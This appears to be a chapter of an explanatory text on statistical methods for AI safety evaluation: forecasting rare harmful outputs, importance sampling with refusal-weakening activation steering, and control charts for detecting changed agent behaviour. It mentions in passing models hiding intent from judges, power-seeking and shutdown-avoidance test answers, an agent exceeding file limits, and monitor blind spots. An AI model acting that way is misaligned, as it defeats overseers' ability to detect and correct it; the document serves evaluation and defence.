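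Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, o3, gave nearly the same ranking, but it is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. They could not compare the other companies' results with real use, because those companies' conversations are private too.

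### What the forecasts can miss

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Finding it would require more conversations or different statistical methods. Even above OpenAI's threshold, the counts can be small. Three cases in 200,000 replies would be consistent with a true rate between 0.5 and 4.4 per 100,000, so some large errors may be due to chance.

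Users may also change what they ask. Williams and colleagues found that rates typically varied more from week to week during one model's release than between successive models, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. Using only the most recent conversations might help with gradual changes, but it wouldn't help much if a new model came with a new tool, because no earlier conversation would contain requests for it.

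Each chat replay also ends after one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. But the old model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation, so the method could miss behaviour that builds up over the new model's own replies or actions, as when Mythos 5 became less and less likely over a long run to acknowledge that its targets were real.

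The judge's errors are harder to notice. The same judge labels the simulated and real replies, so a forecast can look accurate when both rates are wrong. The judge also relies on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, and would miss them if that reasoning no longer showed the model's intentions.

New kinds of misbehaviour are especially easy to miss. To imitate misbehaviour that nobody had thought of, researchers for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) removed categories one at a time from the instructions of the monitor that reads coding agents' work. The monitor still gave 95% of the severe cases at least the third-highest severity level, but placed fewer than half in the top two levels, which human reviewers mainly read.

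OpenAI developed the method, ran the tests and judged the results with its own models, on data that nobody else can examine. Williams and colleagues publish unfavourable results, including the failed comparison with the no-change assumption. But after forecasting GPT-5.5's behaviour, OpenAI changed the simulation so much that it could no longer check those forecasts fairly. An outside auditor could strengthen the evidence by holding the final forecasts before a release and then independently judging a sample of the real conversations.

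## Estimating behaviour too rare to appear in a test

If a behaviour occurs once in ten million replies, evaluators would need about 30 million runs with no events to bring the zero-event bound down to that rate. A service that answers a billion messages a day would produce the behaviour about 100 times a day. Deployment Simulation can't measure such a low rate either. Several research groups have therefore tried to estimate such rates from a few hundred or a few thousand runs.

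### Which prompt arrives, and which tokens follow

How often a behaviour occurs depends on the prompts users send and the tokens the model samples in reply. A rate of one in 100,000 could mean that every prompt has a tiny chance of producing the behaviour, or that a few prompts always produce it. Repeating an ordinary prompt would reveal only the first case. The methods vary the prompts, the sampled tokens or both.

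| Method | Prompts | Token choice |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecasting | Vary | Measured separately for each prompt |
| Sequential thresholds | Vary | Usually fixed, by always taking the top token |
| Importance sampling | One fixed prompt | Varies |

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the problem when the prompt varies and the model always picks its most likely token. Each prompt then either triggers the behaviour or doesn't, and the rate is the fraction of prompts that do. Wu and Hilton point out that when no sample shows the behaviour, direct sampling can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

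### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, get more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply shows the behaviour. A prompt that has only ever produced refusals may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour. The researchers measure this probability for a modest set of prompts and forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

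They first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and spreads out probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near zero. They then take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score higher. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for many distributions the highest values fall roughly on a straight line in such a plot. If $S(\psi)$ is the fraction of prompts with a score above $\psi$, the line is

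$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

with a negative slope $a$. To forecast the riskiest prompt among $n$, they extend the line to the point where $S = 1/n$ and convert the score back into a probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Suppose evaluators test 1,000 prompts. The tenth-highest score, which marks roughly the top 1%, is −2.6, and the highest, which marks the top 0.1%, is −2.0. A tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore raises the highest score by 0.6.

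| Riskiest prompt in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.6 | 0.00014% |
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.4 | 1.7% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.8 | 11% |

None of the 1,000 prompts would be likely to produce the behaviour if the evaluators ran each one once. But the forecast is that a service receiving 100,000 such prompts will get one that produces the behaviour in about one of every nine runs.

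Jones and colleagues also use the same line to forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%, and the chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour when each prompt gets a single reply. That chance can be high even when no prompt is especially risky. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 prompts that each carry a risk of one in 100,000.

For their main experiments, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured elicitation probabilities in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They then used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which assumes that $-\ln p$ has a log-normal distribution.

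The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better on all three, probably because the log-normal curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, which provide little information about the riskiest ones. The errors are still large, since an error of 1.7 is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases,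 and the log-normal curve's in 72%. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

A forecast from ten points also depends heavily on which queries are in the set. The riskiest query among 1,000 could easily be one that turns up once in 300 queries or once in 40,000, but the method always treats it as roughly one in 1,000. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty range for individual forecasts, but list one as something to add.

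In a further experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself, under different standing instructions. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of the misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. A developer would need a forecast when no instruction in the evaluation set had pushed the probability above 50%. In those cases the errors were larger and closer together, at 14 and 18 points.

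### What the straight line leaves out

Most of these elicitation probabilities were too small to measure by sampling. For most of the chemical and biological forecasts, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, which takes a single pass through the model. This probability excludes replies that give the same information in other words. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, identify the reliance on a hand-written sentence as a limitation of the method.

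Jones and colleagues ran a smaller check with sampled replies. They collected at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telling keyword. The average error for the riskiest query was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. That error isn't comparable with the 1.7 in the table, because the forecasts covered a much narrower range. 100 replies are too few to measure a probability far below 1%. Predictions of whether any query would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time.

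The method also assumes that the line stays straight out to the number of prompts the service will receive. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that this isn't true of several common distributions, including the log-normal, and that a type of task too rare to appear in the evaluation set can make the forecast far too low. Suppose one user in 5,000 writes in a format that makes the model comply 90% of the time. A service with 100,000 prompts would receive about 20 in that format, but a test set of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none, and a line fitted to the other prompts carries no information about them.

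Jones and colleagues also assume that the evaluation prompts come from the same distribution as those the model will receive in deployment. They suggest taking evaluation prompts from past conversations or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers change their prompts in response to the model.

### Splitting one tiny probability into larger ones

Evaluators can also work toward the rare behaviour in stages instead of extrapolating from a line. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, with a method called RareTrap. They study two behaviours, extreme repetition and runaway length. A runaway reply has at least 20,000 tokens and wastes computing power.

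Suppose evaluators send a model 1,000 random prompts and find that the longest 10% of replies have at least 300 tokens. They keep those 100 prompts and make small random changes to them. If a changed prompt still gets at least 300 tokens, they keep it, and otherwise they count the earlier prompt again. This gives them a new set of 1,000 prompts that all pass the first threshold. In this set, the longest 10% of replies have at least 600 tokens, so they repeat the process from there. In the third set, 40% of replies reach 20,000 tokens. The estimated rate is

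$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.004$$

or one prompt in 250. Multiplying is valid because each fraction is a conditional probability, the share of prompts passing one threshold that also pass the next. The rule for accepting changes has to preserve the relative frequency of the prompts within each set. Otherwise the fractions would describe whichever prompts the search happened to favour.

This takes 2,800 replies, 1,000 for the first set and 900 new ones for each later set. Sampling 2,800 replies directly would find about 11 runaway ones, so the advantage is modest here, but it grows quickly as the behaviour gets rarer. Estimating a rate of one in a million would take six sets and about 5,500 replies, while 5,500 direct samples would almost certainly contain no example of the behaviour.

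The example is close to a real result for Qwen3-14B, where the thresholds were 330 and 562 tokens and 39% of the last set reached 20,000 tokens. The table shows this and other results for runaway length, with prompts from the same generator.

| Model | Intermediate thresholds, in tokens | Estimated rate | Replies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | None | 100% | 200 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7,070 | 7.2% | 1,900 |
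| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 3,706 | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | 330; 562 | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 2,035; 3,652 | 0.13% | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 878; 1,719; 8,118 | 0.034% | 3,700 |

The ten open models always output the most likely token, so their rates are the fraction of prompts that produced the behaviour. GPT-5.4 and Claude ran with their providers' default sampling, so their rates reflect randomness in both the choice of prompt and the sampling of tokens. In 16 of the 40 tests of open models, the behaviour was so common that the first 200 prompts were enough.

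Eshra and colleagues describe these rates as a controlled way to compare models, not as forecasts of how often the behaviour will occur after release. RareTrap turns 200 random numbers into a string of 40 tokens from a small model's vocabulary. This lets the researchers make small changes to a prompt, but it doesn't produce messages that people would send. Changing the small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the rate of runaway replies was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts built from Qwen's. The provider's safety filter also blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, so the estimate for Claude partly reflects the filter.

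The researchers checked RareTrap against direct sampling in four cases, running it five times in each. In all four, the average of the five estimates fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling, as did most of the individual estimates. They limit their claims about accuracy to the range of rates these cases covered, because direct sampling becomes impractical for much rarer behaviour. A single run is also likely to have a larger error than the average of five.

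*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses rising thresholds to estimate rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The rare event is a particular token becoming the top choice of a transformer with one to four layers. The score is continuous because it reflects how strongly the model favours that token. The method changes the model's internal activations, the numbers from which it computes its output, instead of changing prompts.

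Their method was generally more accurate than the best earlier one when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could do better, because it tended to overestimate. Evaluators looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, but many false alarms would waste their time.

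### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

When the question is how often a model answers one particular prompt harmfully, evaluators can use importance sampling. They draw replies from an altered model that behaves badly more often, then correct for the alteration. If $p(x)$ is the probability of reply $x$ under the original model and $q(x)$ its probability under the altered one, the estimate from $k$ replies is

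$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the altered model gives harmful replies half the time, and each harmful reply is 5,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. Each harmful reply then counts as 1/5,000. If 500 of 1,000 replies are harmful, the estimated rate for the original model is 500/5,000 divided by 1,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 replies from the original model would probably contain no harmful ones.

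The correction fails if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of harmful reply. For example, half of the original model's harmful replies might begin with a refusal and then give the instructions anyway. A model altered to almost never refuse would rarely write such replies, so the sample would probably contain none, and the estimate would be about half the true rate.

Angell and colleagues build the altered model by activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations as it generates text. They find the direction that separates activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones and partly remove it, which makes the model refuse less often. To keep the altered model close to the original, they can blend the two models' token probabilities or switch to the original after the first few tokens.

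They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, without adding any text designed to get around safety training. They first sampled 10,000 replies per request at a temperature of 1 to get a direct count for comparison.

| Model | Harmful when always taking the top token | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
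| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly labelled one harmless reply in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" reply for 63% of requests, even if there were none. But for 82% of requests, the judge found nothing harmful in Olmo's 10,000 replies, so it must have been very accurate on Olmo's refusals. It may have made more mistakes with other models' replies.

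With 1,000 replies from the altered model, the importance-sampling estimates agreed with the direct counts for most requests. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies than direct sampling for the same accuracy. They also used it to estimate how often two models flatter users or invent facts in response to leading questions. Its advantage over direct sampling was greater when the behaviour was rarer.

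Direct sampling can't confirm the method's smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, so it is safer to read them as "very rare" than as measurements. Even ten harmful replies in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%, and the comparison with direct counts leaves out requests that had no harmful replies in the direct sample.

Such a rate may also apply to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewrites were not meant to get around safety training, but the estimated rates often shifted by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4 gave a harmful reply to one request about spreading xenophobia in about one run in a million, while the estimate for the riskiest of that request's 25 rewrites was 19%. The riskiest rewrite exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording, but it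 matters to a company whose users phrase requests in many ways.

Because of this sensitivity, Angell and colleagues combined importance sampling with forecasting over prompts. They used the estimated rates for 30% of the rewrites to predict the highest rate among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were close. This is an easier test than those of Jones and colleagues, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and the random split presumably put rewrites of the same request in both groups.

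Importance sampling requires the token probabilities of both models, and steering requires access to the original model's weights. A company could use the method on its own models, but outsiders couldn't use it on a closed service. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single replies from models without a reasoning stage, although they describe how to extend it to longer conversations.

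### A benchmark with the rare replies already counted

Testing these methods is difficult because the true rate is usually unknown. *PosteriorBench* obtained accurate rates by generating 50 million replies to each of 20 real user prompts, a billion in total. It used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and limited replies to 50 tokens to keep the computation manageable. It looked for seven features that a program can find by matching text, such as profanity, a Chinese character, or a mention of goblins. It selected 21 combinations of prompt and feature as tasks, with rates from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. Even the rarest feature should occur about 500 times in 50 million replies, which gives a standard error below 5% of the rate.

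A method must produce a sampler, an altered version of the model that shows the feature in at least 10% of its replies. The benchmark measures how many model calls it takes to build the sampler and how closely the sampler's examples match the original model's. A good sampler covers all the ways the original model would show the feature, without producing examples the original model would almost never write. In one task, the question was what "get sandbagged" means, and the feature was profanity. Typical examples from the original model were ordinary explanations that happened to contain a swear word, while a sample from the steered version was mostly garbled text.

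None of the methods produced faithful results with little compute. Prompts written to elicit the feature did not need much compute, but their results improved little beyond about 100,000 model calls. Training the model on real examples of the feature gave better results after about a million calls, but somebody first has to find those examples by ordinary sampling, which the methods are meant to avoid. Several more elaborate training methods from earlier work did no better.

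The poor match also made estimates of the rate less accurate. With 960 replies from each sampler, importance sampling based on the best prompt methods was off by an average factor of roughly 20 to 90. Training on real examples, at the largest budget of about four million calls, reduced the average error to a factor of about four. Counting events in four million ordinary replies would have been much more accurate, since even the rarest task would produce about 40 events, with a standard error of 16%. At these rates, the main reason to build a sampler is to obtain many examples to study. Using one to estimate the rate would be more useful for behaviour rarer than anything in the benchmark.

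Importance sampling worked when the sampler was good. The median estimate was only about 7% too low in cases where the researchers calculated that 960 replies were enough. Most of the other estimates were too low, often by a large factor, and an evaluator who doesn't know the true rate might not notice.

These results are less favourable to steering than those of Angell and colleagues. Steering reached the 10% requirement in 12 of the 21 tasks and failed completely in the other nine. Success depended more on the feature than on its rarity. On a larger set of 108 combinations, steering never failed for profanity or Chinese characters and always failed for mentions of goblins or ChatGPT. This may be because refusing is a general tendency that steering can weaken, whereas mentioning goblins is too specific to steer in this way. The 10- to 20-fold saving may therefore apply to refusals and similar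 traits but not to every rare behaviour.

The benchmark covers very short replies from a weak model, but limited tests on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters gave similar results. The methods did even worse on two features that a language model had to judge, including false claims to have a human body.

### Does the behaviour come in degrees?

Sequential thresholds need a score that shows how close a reply came to the rare behaviour. If the behaviour is reaching 20,000 tokens, length provides that score, because a reply of 8,000 tokens comes closer than one of 300. *PosteriorBench* argues that most behaviours of interest are either present or absent. If an agent doesn't try to hack a website, for example, there may be nothing to measure. A classifier's confidence or a judge's rating could supply a score, but the paper argues that someone would have to design it carefully for each behaviour.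 The benchmark therefore gives every method only a yes-or-no label and leaves out methods that need more.

This objection applies to some methods more than others. Importance sampling needs only the yes-or-no label. Jones and colleagues also start from a yes-or-no behaviour, but instead of grading replies they grade each prompt by its elicitation probability, which can take any value between 0 and 1. But measuring that probability for a rare behaviour requires either token probabilities or a great many replies.

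Newer methods still rely on signs of progress towards the rare behaviour. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that draws replies only from the original model, so it doesn't require building an altered one. At intervals as the model writes, the method shifts effort towards the unfinished replies that seem most likely to end in the rare behaviour. The paper reports better efficiency than direct sampling on safety-related tasks. But if nothing in the unfinished replies distinguishes the few that will end in that behaviour, the method has no basis for favouring any of them.

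For the file-sorting agent, evaluators could try scoring runs on the severity scale for near-limit actions. They would start with 1,000 versions of the job, keep those in which the agent took the boldest actions, vary them slightly, and repeat until some runs ended with a changed contracts folder. This would work if the agent usually becomes bolder before it crosses the limit. If half of all crossings happened in jobs where the agent had otherwise been careful, evaluators would discard most of those jobs in the early stages, and their estimate could be about half the true rate. The error would be hard to notice because in all the surviving runs the agent would approach the limit gradually, as expected.

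The evaluators could first test the scale on a crossing common enough to count directly, such as deleting a fifty-first file without asking. If the staged estimate matched the direct count, they would have some reason to trust the scale for that kind of crossing. They would still have to judge whether rarer crossings, such as changing the contracts folder, develop the same way.

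## How to tell ordinary variation from a fault

Suppose the company updates its file-sorting agent. In about 8% of runs, earlier versions deleted at least one near-copy without comparing the contents. The new version does so in 13 of 100 runs. The evaluators could withdraw the update, edit the agent's instructions or do nothing. The right choice depends on whether the agent's behaviour has changed or whether two sets of 100 runs of the same version might differ by this much. Factories have long faced the same decision, and their methods carry over to language models with some adjustments.

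### Common causes and special causes

In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), Shewhart asks the reader to write the letter "a" repeatedly. The copies all differ, but they stay within a range that distinguishes one person's writing from another's. Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, concluded that even a controlled quality must vary. He called a process controlled when past experience lets us predict, within limits, how it will vary. According to MacTutor, an online archive on the history of mathematics, he separated chance causes, which produce random variation inherent in the process, from assignable causes, which people should find and eliminate.

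The statistician W. Edwards Deming called the sources of ordinary variation common causes and the sources of faults special causes. For a language model, the random draw of tokens is a common cause, and so is an ambiguous instruction that every run receives. A full disk in one run is a special cause, as is an unannounced change to the model.

*Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971) plots the share of defective items that each of 20 factory workers produced in a week. The shares differ, but they fit a single stable process that produces 2% defective items. If each worker had made 100 items, counts from zero to six would have been within the usual limits for this process. A manager who reprimanded a worker with six defects would have been reacting to chance. Only management could reduce the 2% rate, by changing something all the workers shared, such as the materials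 or the lighting.

Evaluators can check whether an agent's failures cluster. If the failures are spread evenly over days, servers and folders, the cause is probably something all the runs share, such as the model, its instructions or its permissions. If most of the failures occurred on one server, evaluators should check that server first.

### Why correcting ordinary variation makes it worse

Shraim explains in *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* that people can mistake a common cause of variation for a special one, or the reverse. Reacting to common-cause variation as if it had a special cause is called tampering. Deming illustrated this with an experiment in which, according to the Deming Institute, someone drops marbles through a funnel onto a sheet of paper, aiming at a target, and moves the funnel to try to improve the aim.

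Suppose the funnel starts directly above the target and the marble lands 3 cm to the right, so the person moves the funnel 3 cm to the left. The next marble would have landed 1 cm to the left of the target without the adjustment, and now lands 4 cm to the left. If $e_k$ is the random error of drop $k$, a fixed funnel gives an error of $e_k$, while moving the funnel after every drop gives

$$z_k = e_k - e_{k-1}$$

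The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and the variance of the result doubles. Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* also finds this doubling and recommends leaving the funnel alone when the process is stable.

Shraim had engineering students launch shots from a catapult at a target 80 inches away. Their shots varied most when they adjusted the catapult to hit the target. The variation fell well below its original level when they held the catapult still and launched every shot in the same way. One shot in the first round was outside the control limits because a hand had slipped.

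Developers risk the same mistake when they edit a prompt after each bad run. If the agent deletes a useful draft, they tell it to be careful. In the next run it asks for permission 30 times, so they tell it to be decisive. Each edit responds to a single run, and neither run shows what the original prompt does on average. The doubling of the variance doesn't carry over exactly, because a new sentence in a prompt can be a real improvement, unlike a shift of a well-aimed funnel. But developers can tell whether it is only by comparing many runs with and without the sentence.

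### Control limits for a rate

A control chart shows how far a rate can move before it deserves investigation. For a behaviour with baseline rate $p$ and $n$ runs per version, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* places the limits three standard errors, or "three sigma", on either side:

$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a baseline of 8% and 100 runs, the standard error is 2.7 points, so the upper limit is about 16%. The lower limit is just below zero, so even a count of zero wouldn't trigger an alarm. The updated agent's count of 13 is within the limits. If nothing had changed, a set of 100 runs would produce a count of 13 or more about 6% of the time.

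A result inside the limits doesn't show that the rate is unchanged. The table compares the three-sigma limit with a stricter one at two sigma.

| Evaluators investigate at | False alarms per version | Chance of noticing a rise to 12% | Chance of noticing a rise to 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 or more runs (three sigma) | 0.2% | 9% | 43% |
| 14 or more runs (two sigma) | 2.8% | 31% | 75% |

The three-sigma limit would miss a doubling of the rate more than half the time. The two-sigma limit is much more sensitive, but over 50 versions with no real change it has a 76% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 11% for three sigma. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general form of such a rule for monitoring a model after release. The monitor computes a statistic as new data arrive and raises an alarm the first time it exceeds a threshold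 set to control false alarms under normal conditions.

The limits are only as reliable as the baseline rate used to calculate them. Eight events in 100 earlier runs are consistent with a true rate from 4% to 15%, while 80 in 1,000 narrow the range to between 6.5% and 9.8%. The earlier runs should also come from several days. If the daily rates vary more than binomial sampling predicts, the evaluators should base the limits on the observed spread between days.

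Evaluators also have to decide whether to update the baseline as versions change. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that learned changing facts from one another. Limits fixed early in the simulation raised repeated alarms as the agents learned, although nothing was wrong. Limits based on the most recent 200 steps avoided most of these alarms. The researchers then had one agent answer other agents with a meaningless phrase increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. The moving limits clearly detected this change when it took 10 steps, but mostly missed it when it took 800, because they moved along with the agent's behaviour.

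Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. The file-sorting company could reduce the risk by comparing each version with both its predecessor and the original. If the rate rose by two points with each update, no single step would look unusual, but after four updates it would have doubled.

### Comparing flips and small samples

Flip counts grow with the number of runs, as in Larsen's refusal study, so they are a poor basis for comparisons. If a model makes one choice 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, going from five runs per prompt to 20 raises the flip rate from 23% to 64%, although the model hasn't changed. A better measure is the chance that two runs of the same prompt disagree, which is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, however many runs the evaluator has. The share of pairs of runs whose labels differ is an unbiased estimate of this chance. If only flip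 rates are available, the evaluator can draw five runs at random from each set of 20 and recount.

Small samples can also make chance variation look like a real difference. AISI tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Claude Mythos Preview on one of its cyber ranges. One succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the other in 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce this gap. If we randomly divide the 20 attempts, nine of them successful, into two groups of ten, the successes split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. This is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two checkpoints had the same success rate.

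The test was too small to show whether the checkpoints were equally capable, so the p-value of 0.37 doesn't mean that they were. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. Because one checkpoint succeeded in three of its ten attempts, the other would have needed at least nine successes in ten to bring the p-value below 0.05.

Evaluators can avoid such results by calculating the number of runs they need beforehand. To detect a change from rate $p_1$ to rate $p_2$ 80% of the time at the 5% level, each version needs about

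$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

| Change to detect | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 30% to 60% | 40 |
| 8% to 16% | 255 |
| 8% to 12% | 880 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |

Fisher's test is conservative with small samples and would need about 50 runs for the first row. A doubling is much harder to detect when the original rate is low, which is a problem for safety testing because the behaviours that matter most are usually rare.

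Published tests often fall short of these numbers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, which measured noise in more than 100,000 paired comparisons of models, criticises leading evaluations for low statistical power. In a paired comparison, both models run on the same inputs, so differences in input difficulty largely cancel out.

### Testing many prompts at once

Gains on some prompts can cancel out losses on others, so evaluators who want to find these changes have to test each prompt separately, which leads to more false alarms. Larsen's study of refusals used 876 prompts. Evaluators who test that many at the 5% level should expect about 44 false alarms even if nothing has changed, so finding 60 apparent changes would be much weaker evidence than it sounds.

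The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each prompt then needs a p-value below 0.00006, and the chance of even one false alarm over the whole set is at most 5%. With five runs per version, even a prompt that changed from always refusing to always complying would have a p-value of 0.008, which is too high to pass. Confirming that change would take at least nine runs of each version. Stricter levels also require more data when comparing average scores. At the 0.1% level, Bjarnason and colleagues would need 20 rounds per coding agent, instead of nine, to detect a two-point difference.

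The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it controls the expected share of false alarms among the flagged prompts. The evaluators rank all $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

They then flag the first $k$ prompts. If many prompts have really changed, $k$ is large and the threshold is easier to reach. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged prompts should be false alarms.

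In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) used this procedure to study upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran 900 questions 50 times on each model, for a total of 135,000 runs. They counted a question as reliably changed if it passed the test and its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points. The table shows four of their nine comparisons.

| Upgrade | Test | Average change, in points | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
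|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

In every comparison, results on some questions became reliably worse, even when the average improved. A company that looked only at the average would have accepted the first three upgrades without noticing that the model now failed some tasks more often. The percentages probably overstate the changes on ordinary work, because the researchers chose tests on which the models gave mixed results.

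To check for false alarms, Xu and Wu pooled each question's 100 results from the two models, assigned them to the models at random and repeated the whole analysis. They found no reliable changes in at least 95% of 1,000 such shuffles. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure more or less guarantees this, because it produces a false alarm in at most 5% of datasets when no question has changed. When many questions have changed, it allows some false alarms among the changes it detects, so a few of the 457 changes Xu and Wu report may not be real. They also tested the three models one after another over two weeks, so a temporary condition could have affected one model's runs. Shuffling can't reveal whether this happened, but alternating between the models would have reduced the risk.

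Single runs would have been a poor substitute for repeated sampling. When Xu and Wu picked one of the 50 runs at random for each model, the two runs differed in the right direction for only 207 of the 457 reliable changes. They showed no change for 232 and the opposite change for 18. In *Beyond the Mean*, an earlier study of small open models, Cacioli (2026) adapted a method that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really changed. Compared with ten runs per question, testing each question once missed 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions.

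### Checking the measurement first

Two judges can produce different rates for the same answers, as Larsen's did, so evaluators who change judges between versions can't compare the new rate with the old one.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) upgraded three open models that scored research proposals and found that the newer versions were not consistently stricter. Qwen became more lenient. Mistral also became more lenient on average, but the larger effect was that 59% of the proposals in its top 30% were replaced. Since 93% of the scores had the same value, tie-breaking must have decided much of that selection. Zhang and Yang recommend scoring a fixed set of examples, which takes about 200 calls, before trusting a new judge with anything important.

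A judge can also change while its name stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) checked for this by having every judge score the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, at the change of day and at the end. If those scores had moved, the change would have come from the judge, because the essays were identical.

Scale AI, a company that builds agents for businesses, reports that results from the same judge-scored test differed by up to 10–15% from one day to the next. It now combines three judges whose prompts have the same meaning but slightly different wording, and says this reduced the variance by at least half. That is plausible, because averaging three independent judges should reduce the judges' share of the variance by two-thirds. But if all three judges relied on the same model and the provider changed it overnight, their scores could shift together, and the average would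 shift too.

### A rule fixed in advance

The company can combine these methods into a written plan before testing an update. First, the evaluators run the current version 1,000 times over several days and find a baseline of 8%. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) argues that attempts to stabilise a model also need a measured baseline, because without one nobody can tell whether an intervention has reduced the variation.

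Next, the evaluators choose one main behaviour, the number of runs and the result that will prompt an investigation. If they chose these after seeing the results, they could, perhaps unintentionally, pick whichever behaviour had changed the most. Suppose they decide to run each update 100 times and investigate if at least 14 runs show the behaviour.

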